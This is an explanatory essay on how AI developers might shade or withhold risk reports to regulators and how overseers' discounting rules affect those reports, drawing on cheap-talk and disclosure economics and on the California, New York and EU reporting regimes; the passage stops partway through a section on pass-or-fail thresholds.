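# Strategic reporting when regulators discount AI developers' risk assessments

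## Who reports AI risk to whom, and what it means to discount a report

Companies that build advanced AI models also do much of the testing that shows how dangerous those models could be. They publish some of the results and send others to government agencies. California already requires the largest companies to do this, and New York will from January 2027. Readers know that the company has a stake in the conclusions of these documents, and they can correct for it by assuming that a reassuring claim is a little too reassuring or an alarming one is a little too alarming. Strategic reporting is the study of how companies act when they expect this correction, and whether readers end up better informed.

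One developer reports to one overseer. The developer is a company that builds an AI model and assesses its risk on a scale from 0 to 100. The overseer is whoever acts on the report, such as a regulator, an outside evaluator or a legislature. The developer knows the true risk, t, and reports a level, m, which is 40 in this example. The overseer cannot observe t, so it bases its decision on an acted-on level, a, which it tries to set as close to t as it can.

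If the overseer takes the report at face value, a is 40 too. A discount is any rule that leads the overseer to act on something other than the reported level. The word is slightly awkward, because an overseer who distrusts reassurance discounts the claim by raising the risk figure.

### Three ways to discount a report of 40

The simplest discount adds a fixed amount, c, to the reported risk, m, so the overseer acts on a = m + c. If the reported risk is 40 and c = 10, the overseer adds a safety margin and acts on 50. If c = −10, it lowers a report it thinks is alarmist and acts on 30.

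An overseer can also give the report less weight. It starts from a prior estimate, meaning the risk it would have assumed with no report at all, and lets the report supply only a share w of the final figure:

a = w × m + (1 − w) × prior estimate

If the prior estimate is 60 and w is 0.5, a report of 40 again leads the overseer to act on 50. The last form is a multiplier. An overseer that scales every report up by a quarter also acts on 50, since 1.25 × 40 = 50.

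So at 40 the safety margin, the half weight and the multiplier all give the same answer. They come apart elsewhere on the scale:

| Reported risk (m) | Safety margin of 10 | Half weight, prior of 60 | Multiplier of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 35 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 90 | 70 | 100 |

The multiplier adds only 2.5 points to a report of 10, though an overseer worried about false reassurance presumably most wants a correction to low reports like this. The half weight pulls low reports up and high reports down towards 60, so an overseer can use it without deciding whether developers tend to understate or overstate risk. A one-point change in the developer's report moves the decision by one point under the margin, half a point under the reduced weight, and 1.25 points under the multiplier. A developer thinking of shading its report will care more about this effect than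 about the size of the correction.

An overseer may add a safety margin to a developer's AI risk report even if they believe the report. Engineers add safety factors to honest measurements because measurements are noisy and a collapsed bridge is worse than an overbuilt one, and an overseer might add ten points to a reported risk for the same reason. But the final figure is the same as if the overseer had added the points out of distrust, so a developer who wants that figure lower has the same reason to report less risk.

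### What developers report, and who receives it

Developers report risk in several forms, seldom as a single number. They publish the results of capability tests, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, and risk reports that use those results to judge how dangerous the model is. They also publish safety frameworks, which set out what the company will do when a model reaches a given level of capability, and they report incidents. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a wider list that includes near misses and upcoming training runs, and sorted the items by who would see them. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all see the material on risks and mitigations, but only governments would see the details of how a company develops its models.

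Legislators have since made part of this compulsory. The table sets out the duties that bear on risk reports.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most risk-reporting duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds | Companies that sign the safety chapter and whose models pose "systemic risk" |
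| To the public | Safety framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model | Same | Summaries, where managing the risk requires them |
| To the authority | Summaries of risk from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety framework and a report on each model, to the AI Office |
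| Incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| State in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In use since 2025 |

The California Legislature's law *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has applied since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The receiving agency has opened a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential.

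New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers must register by the day it takes effect, and registration opens on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two states as identical. The laws differ in timing and in who controls it. A California developer may replace the three-month cycle for internal-use summaries with another reasonable schedule of its own by telling the agency, while in New York the state office has to agree to the change, under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). New York's 72-hour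 period for reporting an incident also starts early, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as one voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this category once its training takes more than 10^25 operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*), a tenth of the American threshold. A company that signs the Code gives its risk assessment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, ordinarily by the time it puts the model on the EU market. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties, which include reporting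 serious incidents, and show compliance some other way. The Act's original timetable let the Commission start enforcing those duties in August 2026.

Neither American statute sets a scale for risk. Each lets the developer define the thresholds at which a capability counts as potentially catastrophic, so one company may rate a capability below threshold when another would find it alarming. This matters for discounting because an overseer who wants to correct both companies' reports must first work out what each was measuring. The 100-point scale used here leaves out this difficulty.

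Neither state makes a model's release depend on the level of risk reported. New York forbids a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers ownership and contact details. The level of risk that officials act on therefore affects softer decisions, such as whether they ask for more information, whom the attorney general looks at, and what the next bill contains. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation.

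Both states prohibit companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties for violations, but exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. As worded, both prohibitions would apply to a company that knowingly exaggerated a danger just as they would to one that hid it.

The statutes mostly lack a way to check developers' reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by the state's expert working group, had called for a "trust but verify" approach, with robust mechanisms for independently verifying safety claims. SB 53 requires a large developer to state how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but does not require it to use any. Kolt and colleagues list steps a government can take when it receives a report, including consulting its own experts, asking the developer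 for more information and ordering further tests. An overseer with the staff and legal power to take all these steps has less need to discount a report than one that has only the document, which it can believe, ignore or adjust.

### Why a developer may want risk to look low, or high

A developer's bias, b, is the risk level it wants the overseer to act on minus the true risk, t. If t is 50, a developer that wants the overseer to act on 30 has b = −20, and one that wants it to act on 70 has b = +20. A developer understates when it reports less risk than it knows of, and overstates when it reports more.

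In the familiar negative case, a company that wants clearance, or wants officials to leave it alone, gains when its model looks safe. Kierans and colleagues argue that competition pushes AI companies to prioritize rapid capability gains over thorough safety work, and that the companies themselves or evaluators they contract do most of the checking.

The positive case, in which a company talks up the dangers of its own product, takes more explaining. One reason is that many capability results are evidence of both danger and commercial value. A model that finds software flaws faster than any human is a hazard, but security teams will also pay for it. A developer may also want public money for defensive research, a say in the rules legislators write, or rules that would burden its rivals more than itself.

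That last motive is weaker than people sometimes assume, at least under current laws. The heaviest duties in California and New York fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue, so a large developer that frightened legislators into passing such a law would have to take on those duties itself. It would benefit only if its competitors found compliance harder.

A company's bias also depends on who reads its report. The same company can want a regulator to act on 30 and a research grant committee to act on 70. A public report reaches both, which limits how far the company can tailor it to either. California's confidential summaries reach only the agency and anyone the agency shares them with.

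An overseer that corrects for a developer's bias in the wrong direction ends up further from the truth than one that makes no correction. Suppose the true risk is 50 and a developer with a positive bias reports 60. An overseer that accepts the report is off by 10. If it instead adds its usual safety margin of 10, because it assumes companies always understate risk, it acts on 70 and is off by 20.

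All of this assumes that the developer knows t, which is generous. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, so t is better read as the developer's honest best estimate. A developer may also prefer not to learn about a risk. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident. If a developer never runs a test because the result might be unwelcome, it has no result to misstate, and a regulator cannot recover one by correcting the developer's reports.

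### Rules of thumb, and discounts that allow for the developer's response

A biased developer does not necessarily report whatever suits it best. Penalties, the effort of keeping a false story straight and plain conscience all make misstatement costly. The misstatement cost, k, measures how steeply that cost rises with the gap between report and truth. A convenient way to write the developer's total cost is

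(a − t − b)² + k(m − t)²

The first term is the developer's loss when the overseer acts on a level other than the one the developer wants. The second is the developer's loss from the misstatement. Squaring makes these losses grow disproportionately as the gaps widen in either direction. When k is zero and nobody can check the report, the report is cheap talk.

If t = 50, b = −20, k = 1 and the overseer takes reports at face value, telling the truth gives the developer a loss of 400, all from the first term. Reporting 30, the value it wants the overseer to believe, also gives a loss of 400, all from the second term. Reporting 40 gives the lowest possible loss, 100 + 100 = 200, so the developer reports 40.

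Now suppose the overseer finds that a few years of such reports ran ten points low, and starts adding ten. This is a fairly careful rule of thumb, since it would have corrected every past report exactly. But those reports were made when the overseer added nothing, and the developer can now recalculate. If it still reports 40, the overseer acts on 50, and the developer's cost is 400 + 100 = 500. If it reports 35, the overseer acts on 45, and the cost is 225 + 225 = 450. The developer therefore reports 35, and the overseer's figure is still five points too low after adding ten.

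An overseer can instead derive its discount from the developer's incentives. It starts from b and k, works out what a developer facing a given discount would report, and looks for a discount that still brings a to t after the developer has adjusted. To do this, the overseer needs some idea of how biased the developer is, in which direction, and how much a misstatement would hurt it. A rule of thumb needs only a track record or a hunch, which is probably why overseers use one.

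Discounting raises two questions. The first is whether it pushes reports towards the truth or further from it. The second is when accurate reporting is sustainable, meaning that a developer who expects the discount still does best by reporting m = t. This second question is separate from whether the overseer ends up with the right figure. If every developer understated its risk by exactly ten points and the overseer knew it, the overseer would still base every decision on the true risk, even though every report was false.

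The worked model combines published parts. The gap between what the sender and the reader want comes from the economic theory of cheap talk, and the cost of misstatement comes from later work on lying costs. The combined model is not taken from any one paper on AI risk reporting, though a close published match may exist. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any company. The proposal by Kolt and colleagues covers the same relationship between developers and governments, but it is a design for institutions, not a game-theoretic model.

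## What an overseer can learn from claims it cannot check and results that can be withheld

An overseer can learn something from a developer's cheap talk, meaning claims that nobody can check and that the developer can make at no expense, if the two sides want roughly the same outcome. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much. In their model, a well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. A sender whose aims differ from the receiver's conveys only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the receiver can learn more when their preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and repaired errors in the proof, but the theorem is correct.

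### Two messages, split at 0.7

Risk runs from 0 to 1 here, and the overseer considers every level equally likely before the report arrives. The developer wants the overseer to act on a level 0.1 below the true risk, so b = −0.1. The developer's loss is the squared distance between the level it wants and the level the overseer acts on.

Exact risk reporting breaks down when the developer wants the overseer to act on a lower figure. If the overseer believed the reports, a developer with a true risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. If the overseer learned to add 0.1, the same developer would report 0.3, and the overseer would again act on 0.4. Reporting a lower number carries no penalty, so the developer can keep undoing the correction until its report reaches the bottom of the scale.

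Two rough messages can last. Call them "lower" and "higher", and suppose the developer sends "lower" when the true risk is below 0.7 and "higher" when it is above. An overseer who knows this acts on the middle of each range, which is 0.35 for "lower" and 0.85 for "higher". The developer has no reason to use the messages differently:

- At a true risk of 0.7, it wants the overseer to act on 0.6. "Lower" leads to 0.35 and "higher" to 0.85, and both miss by 0.25, so it is indifferent.
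- At 0.8, it wants 0.7. "Higher" misses by 0.15 and "lower" by 0.35, so it admits to the higher risk.
- At 0.6, it wants 0.5. "Lower" misses by 0.15 and "higher" by 0.35, so it sends "lower".

The developer at 0.8 would understate its figure by 0.1 if it could, but the two available messages don't allow such a small lie. If it sent "lower", the overseer would act on 0.35, which is lower than the developer wants, perhaps because it expects to be blamed for an accident that closer supervision would have prevented. A developer that always wanted the lowest possible figure would send "lower" whatever the truth, and the overseer would learn nothing.

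A developer at the split, s, is indifferent between the two reports, so the estimate it wants the overseer to act on, s − 0.1, must be halfway between the two the overseer would use, s/2 and (1 + s)/2. That halfway point is s/2 + 0.25, which gives s = 0.7. In general, s is 0.5 plus twice the downward bias, so a bias of 0.25 pushes the split to 1. No developer below the very top of the scale would then send "higher", and the overseer is left with its prior estimate of 0.5.

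Smaller biases allow more categories. The last column below gives the overseer's typical error, meaning the square root of its average squared error.

| Size of downward bias | Most categories possible | Splits | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.36, 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

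In every row with a split, the ranges get narrower towards the top of the scale, so a report of low risk is less precise than a report of high risk. With a bias of 0.1, "lower" covers 70% of the scale and "higher" only 30%. When a developer with a motive to play down risk reports a high level, the overseer can take that quite seriously.

The splits in the table are also the best case. The overseer may instead ignore all reports, in which case the developer may as well say anything. Neither side then gains by changing its behavior alone. Game theorists call this outcome babbling, and it is always possible when reports affect the two sides only through the overseer's response.

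This vagueness hurts the developer too. With a bias of 0.1, its average loss is about 0.04 under the two messages, but would be only 0.01 if the overseer always knew the exact risk. The developer would therefore prefer an arrangement that forced it to tell the truth if it could choose one before learning how dangerous its model is, even though it would want to distort its report once it knew.

### Why a correct discount does no damage to free claims

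Any two distinct messages could replace "lower" and "higher". Suppose that developers below 0.7 all report a risk of 0.1 and developers above 0.7 all report 0.5. An overseer who knows this convention adds 0.25 to a report of 0.1 and 0.35 to a report of 0.5, and so acts on 0.35 and 0.85 as before. If the convention drifts to reports of 0 and 0.2, the overseer adds 0.35 and 0.65 and still acts on the same two levels.

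Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, proved the general version. If everyone swaps the labels on messages that don't themselves affect payoffs, and the receiver reinterprets them to match, the result is another equilibrium with the same decisions. Sobel's examples of false claims that need not deceive include sellers who inflate a product's quality and referees who overstate a candidate's abilities. When readers fully expect the exaggeration and discount it, their beliefs are accurate.

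A correct discount translates what developers say. It doesn't make their exaggeration worse in any way that matters, because their words had no fixed meaning to begin with. The developers' bias limits how much the overseer can learn, and changing the discount can't raise that limit.

This is also a weakness of the model as a description of real reports. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, pointed out that pure cheap talk has trouble explaining why stock analysts with a conflict of interest inflate their recommendations, since a lower recommendation would convey the same information if everyone understood it. Kartik explained the inflation by assuming that lying is costly.

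The overseer also has to translate the reports correctly. Suppose it believes the bias is 0.1, and so acts on 0.35 and 0.85, but the true bias is 0.2. The developer now reports "lower" whenever the true risk is below 0.8, because at 0.8 it wants the overseer to act on 0.6, halfway between the two figures. The average risk behind a report of "lower" is then 0.4, but the overseer acts on 0.35. It can correct this error only if it later learns how risky the models were.

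### What people did in the laboratory

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, working paper 2003, published in a journal in 2006) tested the theory on students, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round a computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability and showed it to a sender. The sender sent a message about the number, and a receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the secret number. Senders earned most when the choice was higher than the secret number by a known gap, d, whereas a developer seeking clearance wants the regulator's estimate of risk to be too low. No two people were paired twice in a session, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

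The theory predicts full honesty at a gap of 0.5, partial honesty at 1.2 and 2, and babbling at 4. Cai and Wang measured honesty by the correlation between the secret number and the message, where 1 means the messages track the number perfectly and 0 means they carry no information about it. The correlation between the secret number and the receiver's choice shows how closely the decision followed the truth.

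| Gap (d) | Number and message: predicted | Number and message: actual | Number and choice: predicted | Number and choice: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Senders revealed less of the truth as the gap widened, as the theory predicts. But at every gap above 0.5, they revealed more than the theory predicts, which Cai and Wang call overcommunication. Cai and Wang found it again when they gave senders a less reliable signal, which showed the true number 90% of the time and a random draw otherwise. This matters for AI because developers only estimate the risk of their own models.

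The extra honesty did not help receivers much. At gaps of 1.2 and 2, their choices followed the truth slightly less closely than predicted. At a gap of 4, they earned an average of 65.84 points a round, but could have expected 71.59 by ignoring every message and choosing 5.

One session of 31 rounds, all with a gap of 4, allows a direct comparison of ways to read a biased report. Cai and Wang calculated what each would have earned against the messages that senders in that session sent:

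| How the receiver reads messages | Expected points per round |
|---|---|
| Believes them | 58.16 |
| Ignores them and chooses 5 | 71.59 |
| Assumes senders add the gap of 4, and undoes it | 71.85 |
| Responds as well as possible to how senders behaved | 76.56 |

Subtracting the known bias from a message worked much better than believing it, but only a quarter of a point better than ignoring it, because senders behaved differently. Of the 32 people in the session, Cai and Wang classed two as truthful, eight as adding the bias to the true number, ten as always saying 9, and four as playing the best strategy against the receivers they faced. The other eight fitted no pattern. A message of 5 could come from an honest sender with a 5 or an exaggerating one with a 1, so subtracting 4 was exactly right for some senders and badly wrong for others. The best response was a milder correction, choosing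 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6 for messages of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

An overseer that reads reports from several AI companies has a similar problem. Even if it knew how much each company would gain from looking safe, it wouldn't know which ones had slanted their reports. The experiment suggests that when only some reports are biased, the overseer does better to move every report partway towards a middling estimate than to subtract the full bias from all of them. Giving reports less weight does roughly this.

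It would be unwise to count on companies to be more honest than the theory predicts, as the students were. Cai and Wang saw no clear trend towards the theory's prediction over 31 rounds, and Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects. But in an experiment with two competing senders, Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, found that senders exaggerated consistently, and increasingly over time. AI developers also compete, and they write these reports repeatedly, with lawyers involved and a great deal of money at stake.

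### Results a developer can hide but not forge

Some of what developers report is harder to fake. An overseer might be able to rerun a published test, or an outside evaluator might confirm the score. The developer can then withhold a bad result but can't report it as a good one. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analyzed this kind of disclosure in 1981, and their conclusions were far more hopeful than those of cheap talk theory.

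Suppose a developer has a test result equal to its true risk and wants the overseer to act as if that risk were as low as possible. If the developer could only make claims the overseer cannot check, the overseer would learn nothing from them. Here, the developer must either publish the result or stay silent.

Suppose the overseer starts by treating silence as an average result, 0.5. Every developer with a result below 0.5 publishes, because its actual figure is better for it than 0.5. The silent developers now all have results between 0.5 and 1, so an attentive overseer treats silence as 0.75. Developers with results between 0.5 and 0.75 then publish too, and the overseer moves to 0.875. This continues until the overseer treats silence as 1, the worst possible level, and every developer with a result below 1 prefers to publish.

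Through this process, which economists call unraveling, the overseer learns every result without a law requiring publication. Kartik notes that when the conflict of interest is large, disclosure of unforgeable results can reveal everything, while cheap talk reveals nothing.

An overseer that assumes the worst when a developer withholds a result is also applying a discount, and a severe one. But this discount doesn't apply to published results, so a developer can't avoid it by making a figure look better, only by publishing one. Once all developers have responded, almost none still withhold results, so the discount rarely applies.

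Unraveling requires that publishing be easy and that the overseer know a result exists, understand it as the developer does, and know which way the developer leans. Suppose half of developers want to look safe, the other half want to look dangerous, and the overseer can't tell them apart. The first group hides high results and the second hides low ones. The withheld results then average 0.5, so the overseer has no reason to read silence as bad news, and half of all results stay hidden even though every developer has one.

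### When the developer may have no result

An AI developer that has published no result for a dangerous capability may be withholding a bad result, or may never have run the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied this kind of uncertainty in financial reporting. Investors can't be sure whether a company's managers have any news to share, so managers can hide bad news by appearing to have none.

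Suppose each developer has a result with probability q and, if it has none, can't prove it. Developers publish results below some cut-off, x, and withhold the rest. Two groups are then silent. A share 1 − q of all developers have no result, and their average risk is 0.5. A share q(1 − x) are hiding one, and their average risk is (1 + x)/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between publishing x and staying silent, so the average risk of the silent developers has to equal x:

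x = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + q(1 − x) × (1 + x)/2] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − x)]

This simplifies to qx² − 2x + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

x = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

If q = 0.8, the cut-off is (1 − 0.447)/0.8, or about 0.69. Out of 100 developers, about 55 publish a result, 20 have none to publish, and 25 hide one above 0.69. The 45 silent developers have an average risk of 0.69, so an overseer who acts on that figure is right on average.

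The cut-off rises slowly with q, reaching 0.82 when 95% of developers have a result and 0.91 when 99% do. The most alarming results, which an overseer most needs, are the last to come out as q rises.

If the overseer reads silence too kindly, more developers hide their results and the overseer misjudges those who are silent. Suppose it treats silence as average, at 0.5. Developers then withhold every result above 0.5, instead of only those above 0.69, and the number hiding a result rises from 25 to 40 in every 100. The overseer also acts on 0.5 when the silent developers' true average is 0.67.

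Reading silence too harshly has a cost as well. The table compares the options when q = 0.8.

| Overseer reads silence as | Results hidden, per 100 developers | True average risk of silent developers | Overseer's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (0.5) | 40 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| The correct average (0.69) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| The worst (1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

If the overseer assumes the worst when a developer reports no result, it sees every result that exists. But it also treats the 20 developers that have no result as if their models were as dangerous as possible, which makes its typical error larger than if it had been too trusting. Assuming the worst is therefore good advice when every developer has a result, but poor advice when a fifth of them have none.

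All of this assumes that a developer can safely claim ignorance. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a paper on how readers judge senders who may not know the facts, discusses a case where that was doubtful. Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, testified that he did not know certain facts. The main legal risk was perjury, and feigning ignorance is no defense to perjury, so it may have been riskier than disclosure. A developer that falsely told an agency it had never run a test would take a similar risk, but one that only left the test out of its report might not.

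### Readers who are too trusting of silence

People seem to be too trusting when others withhold information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Participants' stated expectations of the other side showed that many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

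The senders' stated beliefs about receivers were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. This is how the cut-off in the worked example falls from 0.69 towards 0.5. A developer can gain from silence even if the overseer isn't wholly naive. If the overseer reads silence as 0.6, the developer will withhold anything above 0.6.

The importance of feedback is a problem for AI oversight, because regulators often get it late or not at all. A receiver in a laboratory can learn soon after a round what a silent sender was hiding. A regulator usually learns what a developer left out only through a leak, an incident or an investigation, perhaps years later. If it never finds out, it has no feedback to help it correct how it interprets silence.

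### Unrun and unpublished model tests

An overseer can draw a conclusion from a missing result only if it had reason to expect one. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises a test of whether its models can help someone make a pathogen, and the risk report for a new model doesn't mention that test. The overseer can reasonably suppose that the developer probably ran the test and got a bad result. If the developer ran a test that no outsider had heard of, the overseer wouldn't notice that the result was missing. Lists of expected tests are therefore useful before anyone has reported a result. An overseer could get much of the benefit by asking a developer to answer "run", "not run" or "not applicable" for every test on the list.

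Developers also choose whether to test, so q depends partly on how the overseer treats silence. Consider a developer that doesn't yet know its risk, considers every level from 0 to 1 equally likely, and can hide a bad result without anyone learning that it ran the test. Apart from its cost, the test can only help the developer, which will publish a result below the level the overseer assumes from silence and hide any other. If the overseer treats silence as a risk of 0.5, testing lowers the level it acts on by 0.125 on average. The average reduction is 0.24 if it treats silence as 0.69, and 0.5 if it treats silence as 1. A developer willing to pay for the test only if the average reduction is at least 0.2 would therefore run it under the two harsher readings but not under the lenient one.

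An overseer that assumes the worst will misjudge developers that haven't tested, but it also gives them a strong reason to start testing. The table of errors leaves out this advantage of harshness because it holds q fixed.

A rule that developers must publish every test they run prevents them from hiding bad results, but on its own it can discourage testing. When every result is published, a test leaves the level the overseer acts on at 0.5 on average. If the overseer also assumes 0.5 when no test is published, the developer gains nothing from testing, so any expense or effort is enough to deter it. The rule works better if the overseer also requires particular tests or treats an untested model as riskier than average.

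Developers can also hide results selectively within a single test. A language model's score can depend on how evaluators prompt it, which tools they give it and how many attempts they allow. Suppose the true risk is 0.5 and five equally defensible versions of a test each give a reading that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A developer that publishes only the lowest reading will report about 0.43 on average. That reading is genuine, and an overseer who reran the same version might get the same score. To correct for the selection, the overseer has to know that the developer ran five versions.

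The American laws described earlier do more to deter false statements than omissions. Their penalties for misleading statements make it riskier to fake a specific test score, and might also apply to some omissions. The largest developers must publish summaries, but they have a lot of freedom to choose what to mention in them.

Developers also sometimes have good reasons to withhold results. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped someone plan an attack could help an attacker. A gap in a public report is therefore weaker evidence of bad news than the same gap in a confidential report to an agency, where the developer has fewer good reasons to hold back. When an outside evaluator's report has redactions, a reader likewise has to weigh how likely the missing lines are to be sensitive against how likely they are to be embarrassing.

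## How a fixed discount changes what developers report

Most risk reports fall somewhere between free claims and results that nobody can forge, because misstatement is possible but costly. Suppose the overseer corrects such reports by a fixed rule, and the developer knows the rule when it writes. With a margin and a weight combined, the overseer acts on

a = w × m + (1 − w) × prior estimate + c

and a misstatement costs the developer k(m − t)². What the developer reports depends on what it wants. It may want the overseer to act on one particular level, it may gain a little from every point it can remove, or it may only need to get under a threshold. The same discount can affect these developers quite differently.

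### A developer with a target

Take a developer that wants the overseer to act on t + b, rather than on the lowest figure it can get. If the overseer gives the report full weight (w = 1) and adds c, the developer's total cost is

(m + c − t − b)² + k(m − t)²

Raising the report slightly changes the first term at a rate of 2(m + c − t − b) and the second at a rate of 2k(m − t). At the cheapest report these two rates cancel, which gives

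m − t = (b − c) / (1 + k)

The discount, c, enters the developer's report with a minus sign, so the report moves in the opposite direction to the discount. The developer reports less risk when the regulator adds a safety margin and more when the regulator applies a haircut.

If b = −10, k = 1 and the true risk is 50, a developer reports 45 when the overseer adds no margin and 40 when the overseer adds 10. The margin leads the overseer to act on the correct figure of 50, but it also doubles the developer's understatement from 5 points to 10. A developer that wants to look dangerous (b = +10) overstates its risk instead, reporting 55 to an overseer that believes it and 60 to one that subtracts 10.

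Each point of margin lowers the report by 1/(1 + k) of a point, so it raises the overseer's final figure by only k/(1 + k) of a point. The final figure is accurate when the margin is −b/k. With b = −10, that margin is 10 points when k = 1 and 20 when k = 0.5, where the developer understates by 20. At k = 0.1 it is 100 points, the length of the whole scale. A margin is therefore least practical where developers lose least by misstating risk, which is presumably where an overseer most wants one.

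A fixed margin also leads unbiased developers to misreport. If b = 0, the developer wants the overseer to get the right answer, and tells the truth when the overseer believes its report. If the overseer instead adds a margin of 10, the developer reports 5 points too low to try to stop the overseer from overshooting. The overseer still acts on a figure 5 points too high.

Under the formula, the biased developer reports the true risk (m = t) only when c = b. For b = −10, the overseer would have to commit to subtracting ten points from the reported risk. A developer with a true risk of 50 would then report 50, and the overseer would act on 40, which is the level the developer wanted but ten points too low.

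Giving the report less weight complicates this. The general solution is

m − t = w × [b − c + (1 − w)(t − prior estimate)] / (w² + k)

Suppose w is 0.5, the prior estimate is 60 and there is no margin, with b = −10 and k = 1 as before. Developers with true risks of 20, 40, 60 and 80 report 8, 32, 56 and 80. The safest developer understates its risk the most because the overseer will raise its figure towards 60. The developer at 80 reports its true risk only because the overseer will lower that figure to 70 anyway.

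The report is true at every level of risk only if the expression in square brackets is zero for every t. That requires either full weight and c = b, which is the concession just described, or w = 0. If w = 0, the overseer ignores reports entirely, so developers have no reason to falsify them, but the overseer also learns nothing from them.

When the penalty for misstatement is small, a developer that wants the overseer to reach a particular risk estimate may respond to a discount by misstating more to make up for it. With k = 0.25 and a true risk equal to the prior estimate, this developer understates the risk by 8 points when its report gets full weight and by 10 points when it gets half weight.

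### A developer that gains from every point

Now suppose the developer always wants the acted-on level to be lower, and each point it removes is worth g. This might describe a company whose insurance premium or compliance bill rises steadily with the risk that officials assume. Lowering the report by one point lowers the overseer's figure by w points, so it earns the developer gw. The developer keeps shading until the cost of one more point, 2k times the existing gap, has risen to match:

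m − t = −g × w / (2k)

The understatement does not depend on c or the prior estimate. A fixed margin changes the overseer's figure but gives this developer no reason to change its report, because understating the risk by one more point benefits it as much as before. Giving the report less weight reduces the understatement in proportion. A multiplier increases the understatement because it makes each reported point count for more. Scaling reports up by a quarter, for example, makes the understatement a quarter larger. Bank supervisors have used this kind of multiplier.

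An overseer looking at past reports may be unable to tell this developer from one with a target. In the table, both developers have a true risk of 50 and a misstatement cost of k = 1. One has a target 10 points below the truth, and the other gains g = 10 from each point.

| Overseer's rule | Target: reports | Target: overseer acts on | Every point: reports | Every point: overseer acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
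| Believes the report | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Adds 5 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 45 | 50 |
| Adds 10 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Half weight, prior of 60 | 44 | 52 | 47.5 | 53.8 |
| Multiplies by 1.25 | 39 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 54.7 |

When the overseer believes them, both developers report 45, which is 5 below the truth. An overseer that later discovered this might reasonably add 5 to each report. That correction is exactly right for the developer that counts every point, but too small for the developer with a target, which responds by lowering its report by another 2.5.

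The difference comes from how much each additional point matters to the developer as the overseer's figure rises. For a developer with a target, a margin pushes the figure further from that target, and under squared loss each further point does more harm. If each point did less harm as the figure rose, a margin could reduce shading. For instance, a company that already expects the closest supervision an agency can offer may see little to gain from a slightly lower figure.

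### A developer that needs to get under a threshold

Many decisions are pass or fail. Developers' own safety frameworks contain thresholds, and a future regulator could set one for releasing a model, though the American state laws do not. Suppose the overseer clears a model if the acted-on level is no higher than T, and clearance is worth G to the developer. If the overseer adds c to every report, a developer has to report T − c or less to get clearance.

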